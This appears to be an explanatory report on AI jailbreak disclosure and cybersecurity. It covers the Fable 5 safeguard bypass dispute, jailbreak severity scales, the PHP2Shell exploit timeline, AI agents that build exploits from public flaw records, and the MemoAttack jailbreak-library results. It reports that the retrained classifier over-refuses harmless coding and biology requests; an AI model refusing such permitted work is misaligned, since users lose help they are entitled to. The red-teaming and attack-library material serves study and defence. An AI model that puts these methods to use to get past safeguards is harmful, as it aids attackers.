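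Anthropic first said that the model had found a small number of minor, previously known flaws. On 30 June, it added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Such code is more serious than a list of bugs, although a script that tests a patch may have to trigger the flaw.

Anthropic then checked whether weaker models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest.

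This is good evidence that Amazon's results gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what the technique could have produced on harder code. Less capable models could find all of these flaws, so the test could not reveal any advantage Fable 5 might have.

The blogger thezvi proposes an experiment that would settle this. Testers would take real, unpatched code containing a flaw that Mythos had found but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Someone who did not know where the flaw was would try to exploit it using Fable 5 and the bypass, and others would try with the two weaker models. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it has not reported such a test.

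### The argument over the order

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the administration's account in a social media post on 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused and the government then issued the order "reluctantly", as Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026) reports. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause would have prevented the order.

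The government had a reasonable argument even if the demonstration was harmless. Anthropic had said that Mythos's abilities were too dangerous for general release, and the safeguards separated Mythos from the public model. If a change of wording could get past them, one harmless result did not prove that the next would be harmless. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none had reached the level of Mythos.

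Officials had also lost some trust in Anthropic before the launch. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later added about 50 more. One of those added was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic cut off a telecoms company soon after the government asked. The news site Semafor reported a suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had already used the Fable bypass, but its sources offered no evidence.

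Anthropic's side denies that the company refused to resolve the issue. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection. On the evening of the order, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It added that withdrawing models on those grounds would stop nearly every new release, because no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

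Most outside experts who spoke publicly agreed with Anthropic about the finding. Moussouris, who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, argued that finding, fixing and testing flaws is the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders. She predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour and any attempt would make the model worse for defence.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook. They wrote that Anthropic's models were very good at finding flaws and building exploits, but that other models could do similar work. Moussouris says that her colleagues had not read the Amazon paper when they signed, so the letter is better evidence about AI models in general than about this bypass. Axios reported that officials regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", but this does not affect her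 technical account.

People who usually favour export controls also criticised the order. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California called it poorly thought out, partly because it barred Anthropic's Canadian and British staff from their own research. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Fortune that the government was relying on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

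The blogger thezvi dismisses the supposed jailbreak as trivial but still argues that Anthropic should have taken the model down while it made its case. A voluntary pause of a few days would probably have cost the company less than 19 days offline, but it would also have shown that a few phone calls without written evidence were enough to take a product off the market.

### The new classifier and what it cost

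On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new safety classifier. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked closely with Anthropic to analyse and approve the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

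Anthropic trained the classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report and says it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the system tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic also says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Amazon's red team helped with the changes, and Amy Herzog, Amazon's cloud security chief, endorsed the result in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*.

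The 99% figure covers one technique. Anthropic has not published the number of attempts behind it or a separate result for reworded versions, which were harder to stop when Peng and colleagues repaired guardrails from a few examples. The block also does little about the flaws described in Amazon's report, because Opus 4.8 found the same ones in Anthropic's tests, so the block matters mainly if the technique could have drawn out something only Fable 5 can do.

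In return, Fable 5 now refuses more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic has not said how many more.

*Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026), from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, reports customers' complaints that, after the change, Fable 5 was more restrictive about coding and refused basic biology questions. Anthropic promised to make the classifier better at telling misuse from legitimate work. Moussouris complained in the title of a July post that the returned model was still slowing defenders down.

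In July Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, data theft, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models cannot | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
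| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, fixing simple or already identified flaws | Allow |

Most of what the Amazon researchers obtained belongs in the bottom two rows. Anthropic had already made its filters more cautious for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and the new classifier blocks even more ordinary repair work. Moussouris was therefore wrong that Anthropic could not stop the technique, but apparently right about who would be harmed by stopping it.

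### Two scales for rating a jailbreak

Security teams have long rated software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which helps them decide what to fix first. Jailbreaks had no accepted equivalent, although 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* had proposed a scoring system modelled on CVSS. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic argued that without a shared scale, developers could not tell which findings were most urgent and governments could not tell when to act.

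Its July post included a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, later published a similar Jailbreak Rating Framework. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

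Both scales cover jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and both use the same four criteria under slightly different names. The Forum scores each from 0 to 3:

| Forum's criterion | Anthropic's name | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Capability gain | No better than existing tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Breadth of capability gain | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
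| Ease of deployment | Ease of weaponization | Needs an expert to steer it | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Discoverability | Needs heavy spending or special access | Anyone can look it up |

The Forum adds the scores and converts the total into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most and limits how much the other scores can change the result.

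Anthropic also adds up its scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. Otherwise, staff can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak produced one exceptionally dangerous result, if no fix was likely soon, or if attackers could combine it with another open finding.

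Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class. It is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. These steps should shorten the time it takes to confirm a jailbreak and build a fix, but the promise takes effect only after someone has noticed and reported the jailbreak.

### One jailbreak scored three times

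Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that gets a model to uncover hard-to-find flaws in one kind of software, and that using it takes only moderate skill. These invented scores use the Forum's criteria:

| Situation | Gain | Scope | Deployment | Discovery | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher keeps the technique private | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Someone posts the technique online | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
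| Ordinary scanners and other models find the same flaws | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6, but no longer a concern on this scale |

The score rises when the technique becomes widely known, because more attackers can use it. It then falls sharply when the results become widely available, because attackers no longer need the jailbreak to get them.

Anthropic makes the same point with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. A jailbroken model that found Log4Shell before any other tool could find it would have deserved a high rating. If a model did essentially the same thing today, the capability gain would be zero, because every scanner detects the flaw.

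Under this rule, the rating of the Fable 5 bypass would have depended on a single disputed number, the capability gain. Anthropic's tests with weaker models imply a gain of zero, which makes the bypass CJS-0 regardless of publicity. If the bypass had given attackers the full abilities of Mythos, as officials feared, the gain would have been 3 and the publicity would have made the rating worse. With a shared scale, both sides could have seen that they disagreed about the gain, but they would still have needed an experiment like the one thezvi proposes to settle it.

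Measuring gain against existing tools also means that weakly defended models can lower the ratings of jailbreaks of other models. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic, which adds little if an attacker could get the same help from a model with fewer safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* states that FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks on two leading models but none on the two strongest. If the weaker pair count as available tools, a serious jailbreak of a stronger model might score low. That is a fair measure of the extra risk from one jailbreak, but it would give every developer a reason to cite its competitors' weak safeguards.

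Anthropic gives a technique a discoverability score of zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, so the same jailbreak is rated lower when its finder behaves responsibly. This makes sense for deciding how fast to respond, but it would be a poor basis for rewards because a researcher who kept a jailbreak confidential could earn less than one who published it.

### How a report reaches a developer

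Amazon had direct contacts at Anthropic and the Treasury. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported in August 2026 that, among leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic had any concrete route for people without such contacts to report jailbreaks.

Both companies run bug bounties for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply, be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. The company then grades their findings against criteria they cannot see. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Researchers who won't sign can stay silent or publish, and attackers can use a published jailbreak until the developer blocks it.

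After the June dispute, Anthropic set up different rules for Fable 5's cybersecurity jailbreaks. Anyone can report one through the bug-reporting platform HackerOne without signing an agreement, but the programme pays nothing. They can publish once they have agreed with Anthropic on when to do so, and they can tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the different rules to outside pressure rather than to any difference in risk, and the timing supports their explanation.

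Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. SpaceXAI directs jailbreak reports to an email address instead. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed that address a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of this silence, since a written record that a company knew of a danger could help someone sue it later. That is plausible, but having too few staff to answer reports would produce the same silence. Researchers have legal worries too, because testing a model for harmful answers usually breaks its terms of use, and the protections that companies offer to people who report software flaws may not cover jailbreaks.

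FAR.AI has good contacts, but Gleave reports that companies still dispute how serious its findings are, set their own deadlines and do not guarantee a fix.

### Sharing between companies

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so reporting it to one developer can leave the rest exposed. The confidentiality agreements do not clearly allow a researcher to warn a second company.

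Developers can warn each other through the Frontier Model Forum, which has arranged an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether, or how quickly, a member that blocks a jailbreak warns the others.

Anthropic has also promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. These commitments should make another surprise like June's less likely, but they do not by themselves protect users of other companies' models.

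In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that gives people outside these companies another way to report problems with AI systems. It sends their reports to the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. The centre contacts the companies affected, helps them agree on a fix, and arranges a period of secrecy before anyone publishes the details. The project is new, and it works only if AI developers choose to respond.

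### What Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose

They ask developers to make four changes now:

- limit confidentiality agreements to harmful answers and full prompts, so that researchers can describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and can warn governments and other developers;
- publish the criteria for a severe jailbreak, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert;
- accept reports all year and for every serious kind of harm;
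- share data on jailbreaks and fixes with other developers regularly.

In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse that would do for jailbreaks what the CERT Coordination Center does for software. It would check who is submitting a report, grade the jailbreak on a common scale, and tell every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time. It could also host shared training data for classifiers. After a limited period of secrecy, it would help researchers publish and pay them from a fund that developers support.

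A clearinghouse could have given officials an independent grade in June, when they were relying on telephone calls and Anthropic was judging its own product. But it would have had little more than a day to do so, between Jassy's call to Bessent and the order, and officials could still have ignored the grade.

Google rejects disclosure programmes because it thinks fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work. It relies instead on feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found a thumbs-down button, which sends no acknowledgement, and a legal form that does not promise any action. Neither has a place to describe how a jailbreak works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute that fixes take long-term work, because rapid response can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

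The Fable 5 case gives each side some support. Anthropic blocked a known technique in less than three weeks, even with a government review, so a developer can act quickly on a clear report. But the fix made the model less useful for ordinary coding and left the underlying weakness in place.

Even if Google is right about how long a full fix takes, that is a poor reason to refuse reports, because a developer must know about an attack to block it even temporarily. The objection matters more for deciding how long to keep a jailbreak secret. Software companies can usually patch a flaw within a few months, and publishing it then does limited harm to users who install the patch. But if a jailbreak still works in reworded forms when the secrecy ends, even a general description could help attackers rebuild it. The clearinghouse would therefore need to test the developer's fix against reworded versions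 before allowing publication.

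## Software exploits: how long defenders have once a flaw is known

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse for jailbreaks that would copy a process software developers already use, in which everyone who knows of a flaw keeps it secret until a fix is ready. In October 2026 that process partly broke down for PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Researchers had found two flaws that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Word of them leaked, and PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, a day earlier than planned.

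The pair became known as PHP2Shell. The Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia went offline as a precaution, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, and an Australian cyber agency took down the website where it published its advice. About three weeks after the fix, ITPro reported millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins.

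### Ten weeks of secrecy and a day of leaks

A PHP developer saw the first signs of the problem in 2024, when an outside company audited the code. The PHP Foundation, which oversees the language, described what happened next in a statement reported in ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026). The security team drafted several fixes for the way PHP handled requests that ran out of memory. It worried about releasing a wrong one, and the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation had few people to spare, with one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*.

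The fault became urgent in the summer of 2026, when a researcher at the security company Calif showed that attackers could use it to run code on a server. OpenAI reported the same underlying fault on the same day. From 11 August the security team put the fix ahead of all other work. Over the following weeks, OpenAI and another security company, Wiz, reported more ways to exploit the fault.

AI models did much to turn old flaws in PHP into a working attack. Wiz's researchers say in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) that the flaws had been there for decades, but that exploiting them took a chain of steps that people could barely manage until leading models made it easier. People still played a large part. At Calif a person decided where to look, and the foundation says a person made every decision and worked on every patch.

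The secrecy lasted about ten weeks and then failed in a day. Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, by a company that runs a firewall for websites, gives the times:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' CVE numbers, which identify publicly recorded flaws, start to circulate without technical details |
| 19:30 | PHP confirms that fixes are coming and moves the release forward a day |
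| About 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its exploit working, and copies spread |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first request from a tool named after PHP2Shell |
| 07:41 | Chainguard, a company that packages software, publishes versions containing the fix |
| 14:00 | PHP releases the fix to everyone |

One of the first people to post the CVE numbers was a self-employed consultant who wanted to warn others. In Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, the consultant apologises and explains that a contact had said there was no embargo, as had the contact's own source, so the secret could get out without malice from anyone in that chain.

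### Why a patch is also a disclosure

As with the patches that Fable 5 wrote for Amazon's researchers, comparing repaired code with the original shows where the flaw was. Anyone can do this with PHP, because its source code is public. A newly added check often shows which situation the programmers had failed to handle. An attacker then looks for an input that creates that situation on a server still running the old version. Compiled programs take more effort because the attacker has to compare machine code, but software tools can help.

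The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) tells developers to keep a fix out of any public copy of their code until they release it. It gives the example of a change labelled as a fix for a named flaw in the login page, and says the label "is the disclosure".

The foundation accused Chainguard of breaking the embargo and letting attackers study the fix while most users were still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the release, saying he had consulted several researchers and made the fix available to everyone, not just to customers. Fastly's times show that Chainguard did not set off the first wave of scanning. The first tool named after the flaw appeared almost four hours before Chainguard's release, and the most widespread exploit kit appeared two and a half hours before it. The release may still have helped attackers whose tools did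 not yet work.

Embargoes give suppliers time to prepare, as when Linux distributors received PHP's patches in advance and their customers did not have to wait for them to package the fix. But the risk that someone leaks the flaw or finds it independently grows as more people are told and the embargo lasts longer. Two companies reported the PHP flaw on the same day, so a hostile group with similar AI tools could have found it during those ten weeks, and there is some evidence that one did.

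### From disclosure to exploitation

Amazon runs decoy servers to attract attackers. Mynavi News' *PHP2Shellの緊急修正だけでは不十分、稼働環境の検証と侵害調査が必要* (2026) reports that these servers recorded an attempt to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, three days before the CVE numbers circulated. Amazon does not know whether any of the early attempts succeeded against a real system. The first confirmed break-ins came later. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) describes a campaign that the security company Dream traced to 23 October, and Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives 30 October for the earliest attacks that Check Point found on its own security products.

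| What counts as the start of exploitation | Time from PHP's release | What the observer saw |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt on a decoy server | 4 days before | Amazon's decoys only |
| First tool named after the flaw | 10 hours before | Requests passing through Fastly's firewall |
| Start of a campaign that broke into real systems | 2 days after | 25 servers, according to Dream |
| First attacks on Check Point's products | 9 days after | Check Point's own gateways |

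The same flaw therefore had a "time to exploit" of anywhere from minus four to plus nine days. An average over many flaws is hard to interpret unless its publisher says which of these events it counts and whether it measures time from the leak, the CVE record or the fix.

Each method can also miss or misjudge attacks. Fastly stored about 250,000 requests from some 3,200 addresses by midday on 22 October, but it recognised them because the tools used the flaw's name, so it would miss an attacker who left the name out. About a third of the traffic contained text presenting it as defensive, for example as an authorised check, but attackers can write that too. Confirmed break-ins are better evidence, but investigators can get those wrong. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, linked an attack on a European government body to PHP2Shell, then withdrew the claim on 25 October because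 it could not show how the attacker had got in.

These blind spots may explain an apparent contradiction. Elizabeth Barron, the foundation's director, said that nobody had reported exploitation before the fix. The early attempts Amazon observed fit that statement if they all failed or if the victims never noticed.

Cloudflare, which screens traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands within an hour after it and hundreds of thousands within two hours. Successful attacks stayed rare, partly because operating systems randomise where programs sit in memory, which makes exploits of this kind unreliable. Publicity probably brought the first scans for PHP2Shell sooner than for an ordinary flaw, and the difficulty of exploiting it probably delayed the first break-ins.

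### Building exploits from public records

Most flaws are easier to exploit, and AI agents can often exploit them from the public record alone. *FORGE* (Shaikh, 2026) collects results from earlier experiments. GPT-4 agents exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when given their descriptions. CVE-GENIE, a system that rebuilds the vulnerable software and attacks it, succeeded on 51% of 841 flaws at $2.77 each. But on CVE-Bench, a set of 40 critical flaws in web applications, the best result was 13%.

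The rates differ so much partly because the tests were different. The 15 flaws are too few to support a general rate. Many of CVE-GENIE's failures came from setting up the old software or from limits on time and money, rather than from the attack itself. A patient attacker with one target in mind could get past some of those obstacles.

Shaikh, who works at the software company Dynatrace, built FORGE to avoid the set-up problem and to get something useful for defenders out of each exploit. The system works in five steps:

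1. An agent gathers the public record of a flaw, security advisories, known exploits and the difference between the faulty and repaired code.
2. A second agent builds a small web application around the faulty version of the software package.
3. A planning agent ranks ways to attack it.
4. An attacking agent tries them in an isolated environment, while a separate model judges how far the attack has got.
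5. If the attack at least triggers the flaw, a rule-writing agent drafts detection rules from a recording of every web request, command and file access.

The judging model bases its verdicts on the application's responses and the state of the server, not on the attacking agent's account of its success. Shaikh checked 91 of these verdicts against the evidence and found 92% fully supported.

| Result | Flaws | Share of 603 |
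|---|---|---|
| The application failed to build or run | 179 | 29.7% |
| No sign of exploitation | 15 | 2.5% |
| The attack triggered the flaw | 81 | 13.4% |
| The attacker stole data or gained other significant control | 295 | 48.9% |
| Full compromise | 33 | 5.5% |

FORGE's 67.8% success rate includes flaws that the agent only triggered. If success means at least stealing data or gaining significant control, the rate is about 54%. At an average of $1.50 per flaw tried, each such success costs roughly $2.80. Trying all of the roughly 48,000 flaws published in 2025 would cost about $72,000, which a criminal group could easily afford.

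Real servers are harder targets than FORGE's applications, which have no login or firewall. The agent that builds the applications also leaves error messages visible and adds data to steal. FORGE leaves out memory errors in C and C++ programs, the kind of flaw behind PHP2Shell. But the attacking agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, and attackers now have much stronger ones.

FORGE's results also cast doubt on how defenders choose what to fix first. Security teams often rely on CVSS ratings and on EPSS, which predicts the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. FORGE succeeded about equally often at every level of both. EPSS partly reflects how much interest attackers have shown, and that interest could spread to neglected flaws once an exploit costs a few dollars. The evidence is thin for flaws with high EPSS scores, though, because about 95% of the flaws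 tested scored below 0.1.

### From the attack to the rule

Systems such as AutoSigma write detection rules from a written report, so the rules can only be as specific as the report. FORGE works from a record of the attack itself. It writes Sigma rules, which search a system's logs, and Snort rules, which inspect network traffic. It stores the finished rules and uses them as examples the next time it handles the same type of flaw.

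Shaikh tested whether going deeper into an attack produces better rules. He counted the values in each rule, such as commands or file paths, that also appear word for word in the recording. Rules from the deeper attacks had 0.307 matching values per recorded event, compared with 0.175 for rules from attacks that only triggered the flaw. The difference is statistically significant only when matches are counted per event, which adjusts for the length of the recording.

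The measure shows that the model did not invent the values, but a rule can also score well by copying details from the recording. A rule that contains a web address from the small application FORGE built matches the recording perfectly, yet may never match an attack on a customer's site. Shaikh says that testing whether the rules catch attacks would require a replay in a real monitoring system, and leaves that for later work.

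The false-alarm test is more direct, though small. Of 392 Snort rules, 93.4% matched none of 1,000 artificial harmless requests. A rule that passes could still wrongly match up to about 0.3% of traffic, which would mean 15,000 false alarms a day on the hypothetical service with 5 million requests a day. The rules that failed mostly covered attacks in which a hostile request looks like a legitimate one, so a rule can't distinguish them without information about what the user is allowed to do.

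### How well models write detection rules

Microsoft researchers tested rule-writing more thoroughly in *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026). They took attacks described in 37 public reports and detection references, carried them out on Linux machines, on a service for running containers and in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and recorded the resulting logs along with ordinary activity. An agent has to find the relevant report, explore the logs, and write a Sigma rule and a working query that picks out the attack.

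The score runs from 0 to 1 and gives some credit for the steps along the way. The best of 16 model configurations, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.637:

| Part of the task | Weight | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and explaining the right report | 12.5% | 0.83 |
| Naming the attack technique | 7.5% | 0.50 |
| Finding the right logs | 10% | 0.82 |
| Running at least two working queries | 5% | 0.86 |
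| Quality of the finished rule and query | 65% | about 0.57 |

The overall score slightly overstates how well the model did on the rule, because it did better on the preparation. The best OpenAI configuration, GPT-5 at medium effort, scored 0.572 overall, and the weakest model, o4-mini, scored 0.360. Newer models would probably do better, but the type of system matters as much as the model. Across all 16 configurations, the average score was 0.585 on Linux tasks and 0.282 on cloud tasks. All eight cloud attacks were in the hardest category and had several steps, so the agent had to connect events from different logs.

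Reading the threat report seems to help less than the headline comparison suggests. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 0.077 on a smaller set of tasks when it had no tools for finding reports, but an agent without those tools automatically loses the marks for finding a report, which were worth about 0.10 for this model. The quality of Claude's finished rules hardly changed. Other models' rules got somewhat worse, by up to 0.07 on a scale of 0 to 1.

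The task is also easier than writing a rule for a new exploit, because the logs already contain the attack. The agent can adjust its query until it finds the right events, and the benchmark scores the query on those same logs. A team writing a rule on the day of an advisory often has no example of the attack to search for, and FORGE would help by producing one.

Another obstacle is that some defenders cannot send their logs to an outside AI company. In *Sigma-Hunter*, Davaslioglu and Kompella (2026) trained small models for disconnected networks, such as military ones, on 3,635 open-source Sigma rules. They kept all the examples made from one rule on the same side of the training-test split, so that a model could not see part of a test rule during training.

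After training, a version of Mistral with 7 billion parameters scored 8.17 out of 10 on 188 test rules, up from 4.61. The best general-purpose model, gpt-oss:20b, scored 7.88. It also judged the answers, but possible bias toward its own answers is less worrying because it didn't come first. A larger weakness is that each prompt included hints taken from the correct rule, such as field names and typical values. The test therefore shows that the trained model can turn an analyst's notes into a rule, but gives little evidence of whether it can find the important details in a report.

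Its most useful finding is that correctly formatted rules can still have faulty detection logic. Llama 4's rules scored 9.09 for valid format but only 6.98 for detection logic. In one example, Sigma-Hunter and gpt-oss:20b each wrote a rule to detect misuse of a particular program. Both rules would pass a format check, but the one from gpt-oss:20b did not require that program, so it could also flag unrelated software. Davaslioglu and Kompella expect an analyst to run each draft on past logs, adjust it and approve it before use.

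### Whether a rule can arrive before the exploit

For PHP2Shell, Cloudflare already had an initial set of rules in place for all its customers, and was revising them, when PHP released the patch. The French hosting company OVHcloud began watching for attacks at its firewall as soon as PHP announced that fixes were coming, according to its *php2shell*. A company that filters traffic for many sites can protect all of them at once by installing one rule centrally.

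These companies benefited from knowing what to look for. *TLP Is Not a Suggestion*, from Akamai, another large filtering company, explains that embargoes give suppliers enough notice to have protection ready when the patch appears. A security team that first heard of the flaw from PHP's announcement of the fix would have started at least ten hours after the scans, but two days before the first campaign that anyone has linked to a confirmed break-in. That is enough time to draft a rule, run it on stored traffic and install it. An easier flaw may leave much less time, especially if agents can build a working exploit for a few dollars.

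PHP2Shell was hard to block with firewall rules because, as Fastly points out, no fixed piece of text identifies the attack. The exploit works by making a request fail at a precise moment. Signatures for jailbreaks have a similar problem when the wording changes but the method does not. A firewall could block the known ways of causing the failure, but attackers were already altering their requests to get past defences, according to IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide*. PHP's advisory, in its *News Archive* (2026), lists settings that block particular routes of attack and warns that none of them makes a server safe.

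Models now draft rules quickly, so testing and approval take up a larger share of the time. Removing the analyst would save hours, but the best model's rules scored only about 0.57 in Microsoft's benchmark. In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 100 papers and concluded that researchers have built agents that can act, but have not yet set clear limits on their authority or made their behaviour auditable. Letting an agent install a rule that only raises alerts seems reasonable, but letting it block traffic without review needs much better evidence than these tests provide.

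### Where installing the fix is the slow step

On 19 November, a month after the release, Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) reported, citing the scanning company Censys, that PHP2Shell had exposed over 50 million servers and that more than half remained unpatched. Counting from Amazon's first recorded attempt, a server patched on release day had been exposed for four days, and one still unpatched on 19 November had been exposed for 33.

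The Censys figure is uncertain. Akamai quotes estimates of two million to just over five million exposed hosts, a tenth of the Censys figure or less, so the companies are probably counting different things. Scanners also tend to rely on a server's version number, and many suppliers add a security fix to an old version without changing the number, so a patched server can look vulnerable. Some servers hide their version, and an expert at the security company Rapid7 told ITPro that outside scans misled administrators both by making safe servers look vulnerable and by making vulnerable ones look safe.

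Even so, many administrators had no simple update to install. Nearly 73% of PHP installations ran versions that the project no longer supports, according to Tom's Hardware. PHP's security team made minimal fixes for three of those versions, but users of older versions had to rely on their supplier or upgrade, which can break a website.

A hosting company can fix a flaw for millions of sites. OVHcloud runs more than 6 million websites on 5,000 servers and offers 15 versions of PHP, eight of which had no official fix. Its engineers wrote, tested and reviewed their own fix and updated every server, so customers did not have to do anything. Customers of a slower host have to wait for it to act.

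PHP inside other products is harder to update. The 25 servers that Dream identified were Palo Alto Networks firewalls, which use PHP for their administration pages. They were running an old version of the company's software, with those pages open to the internet. Dream says the attackers went from the first request to lasting control of a device in less than 15 minutes. The owner of such a firewall may not know it contains PHP, and has to wait for the manufacturer's update, which some embedded systems will never get.

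A patch also leaves earlier damage in place. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* explains that one version of the attack could read passwords and access keys from a server's memory without running any code, so it left no malicious file to find. Amazon advises looking for signs of a break-in from 17 October onwards, rather than from the day of the fix. Administrators of exposed servers may have to replace every password and key those servers held, which takes far longer than installing an update.

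On 19 November PHP released fixes for 18 more flaws, seven of them critical. The security company Depthfirst had found one of the critical ones using AI models tuned for security work. These flaws affect only unusual set-ups. Still, administrators who had not finished October's update now had two to install, and attackers had a new set of changes to study.

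## How self-updating defences can leak attack knowledge

PHP's fix showed attackers where to look for the flaw, even though it contained no exploit. A self-updating guardrail could give away more, because it depends on a collection of attacks. An attacker might steal the collection, trick the system into revealing it, find it in a public repository, or infer parts of it from what the guardrail blocks.

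### What an attack library is worth to an attacker

*Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a good library of jailbreak methods helps an attacker. Its program, MemoAttack, stores methods along with how often each has worked, and uses that record to choose methods for each new request. The researchers tested versions of the program with parts removed against Qwen3.5, an open model, allowing up to 80 attempts on each of 150 harmful requests.

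| Version | Requests on which the attack succeeded | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| Full program | 93.3% | 12.1 |
| Library kept, methods chosen at random | 78.7% | 26.0 |
| No library | 72.0% | 25.4 |

Without the selection method, the library added about seven percentage points but did not reduce the number of attempts. Choosing methods by their past results and the state of the attack added another 15 points and halved the number of attempts. A stolen library would therefore be most useful to an attacker if it included test results. DARWIN's pool of strategies in effect includes them, because a strategy enters the pool only after succeeding at least 80% of the time against a test model.

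A thief who stole IntelHub, Cisco's internal library, might find reports with step-by-step attack instructions and opinions on whether a signature could catch each attack. Those opinions could show which attacks Cisco expects to find difficult to detect. The archive of low-scoring items might be even more useful, since it contains attacks that Cisco's software scored too low to send to an analyst. But many of Cisco's sources are public, so for much of the material a thief would mainly save the work of finding and reading it. The theft of attacks that Cisco's own researchers found and never published would be more serious.

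GuardrailAgent also starts with mostly public material, but its feedback loop adds prompts that users have sent. Chang and colleagues describe a method that stores the missed prompt itself, but they say in their ethics section that the system keeps no raw prompts, only anonymised summaries or embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. In the same section, they also describe a mode that stores no prompts or answers.

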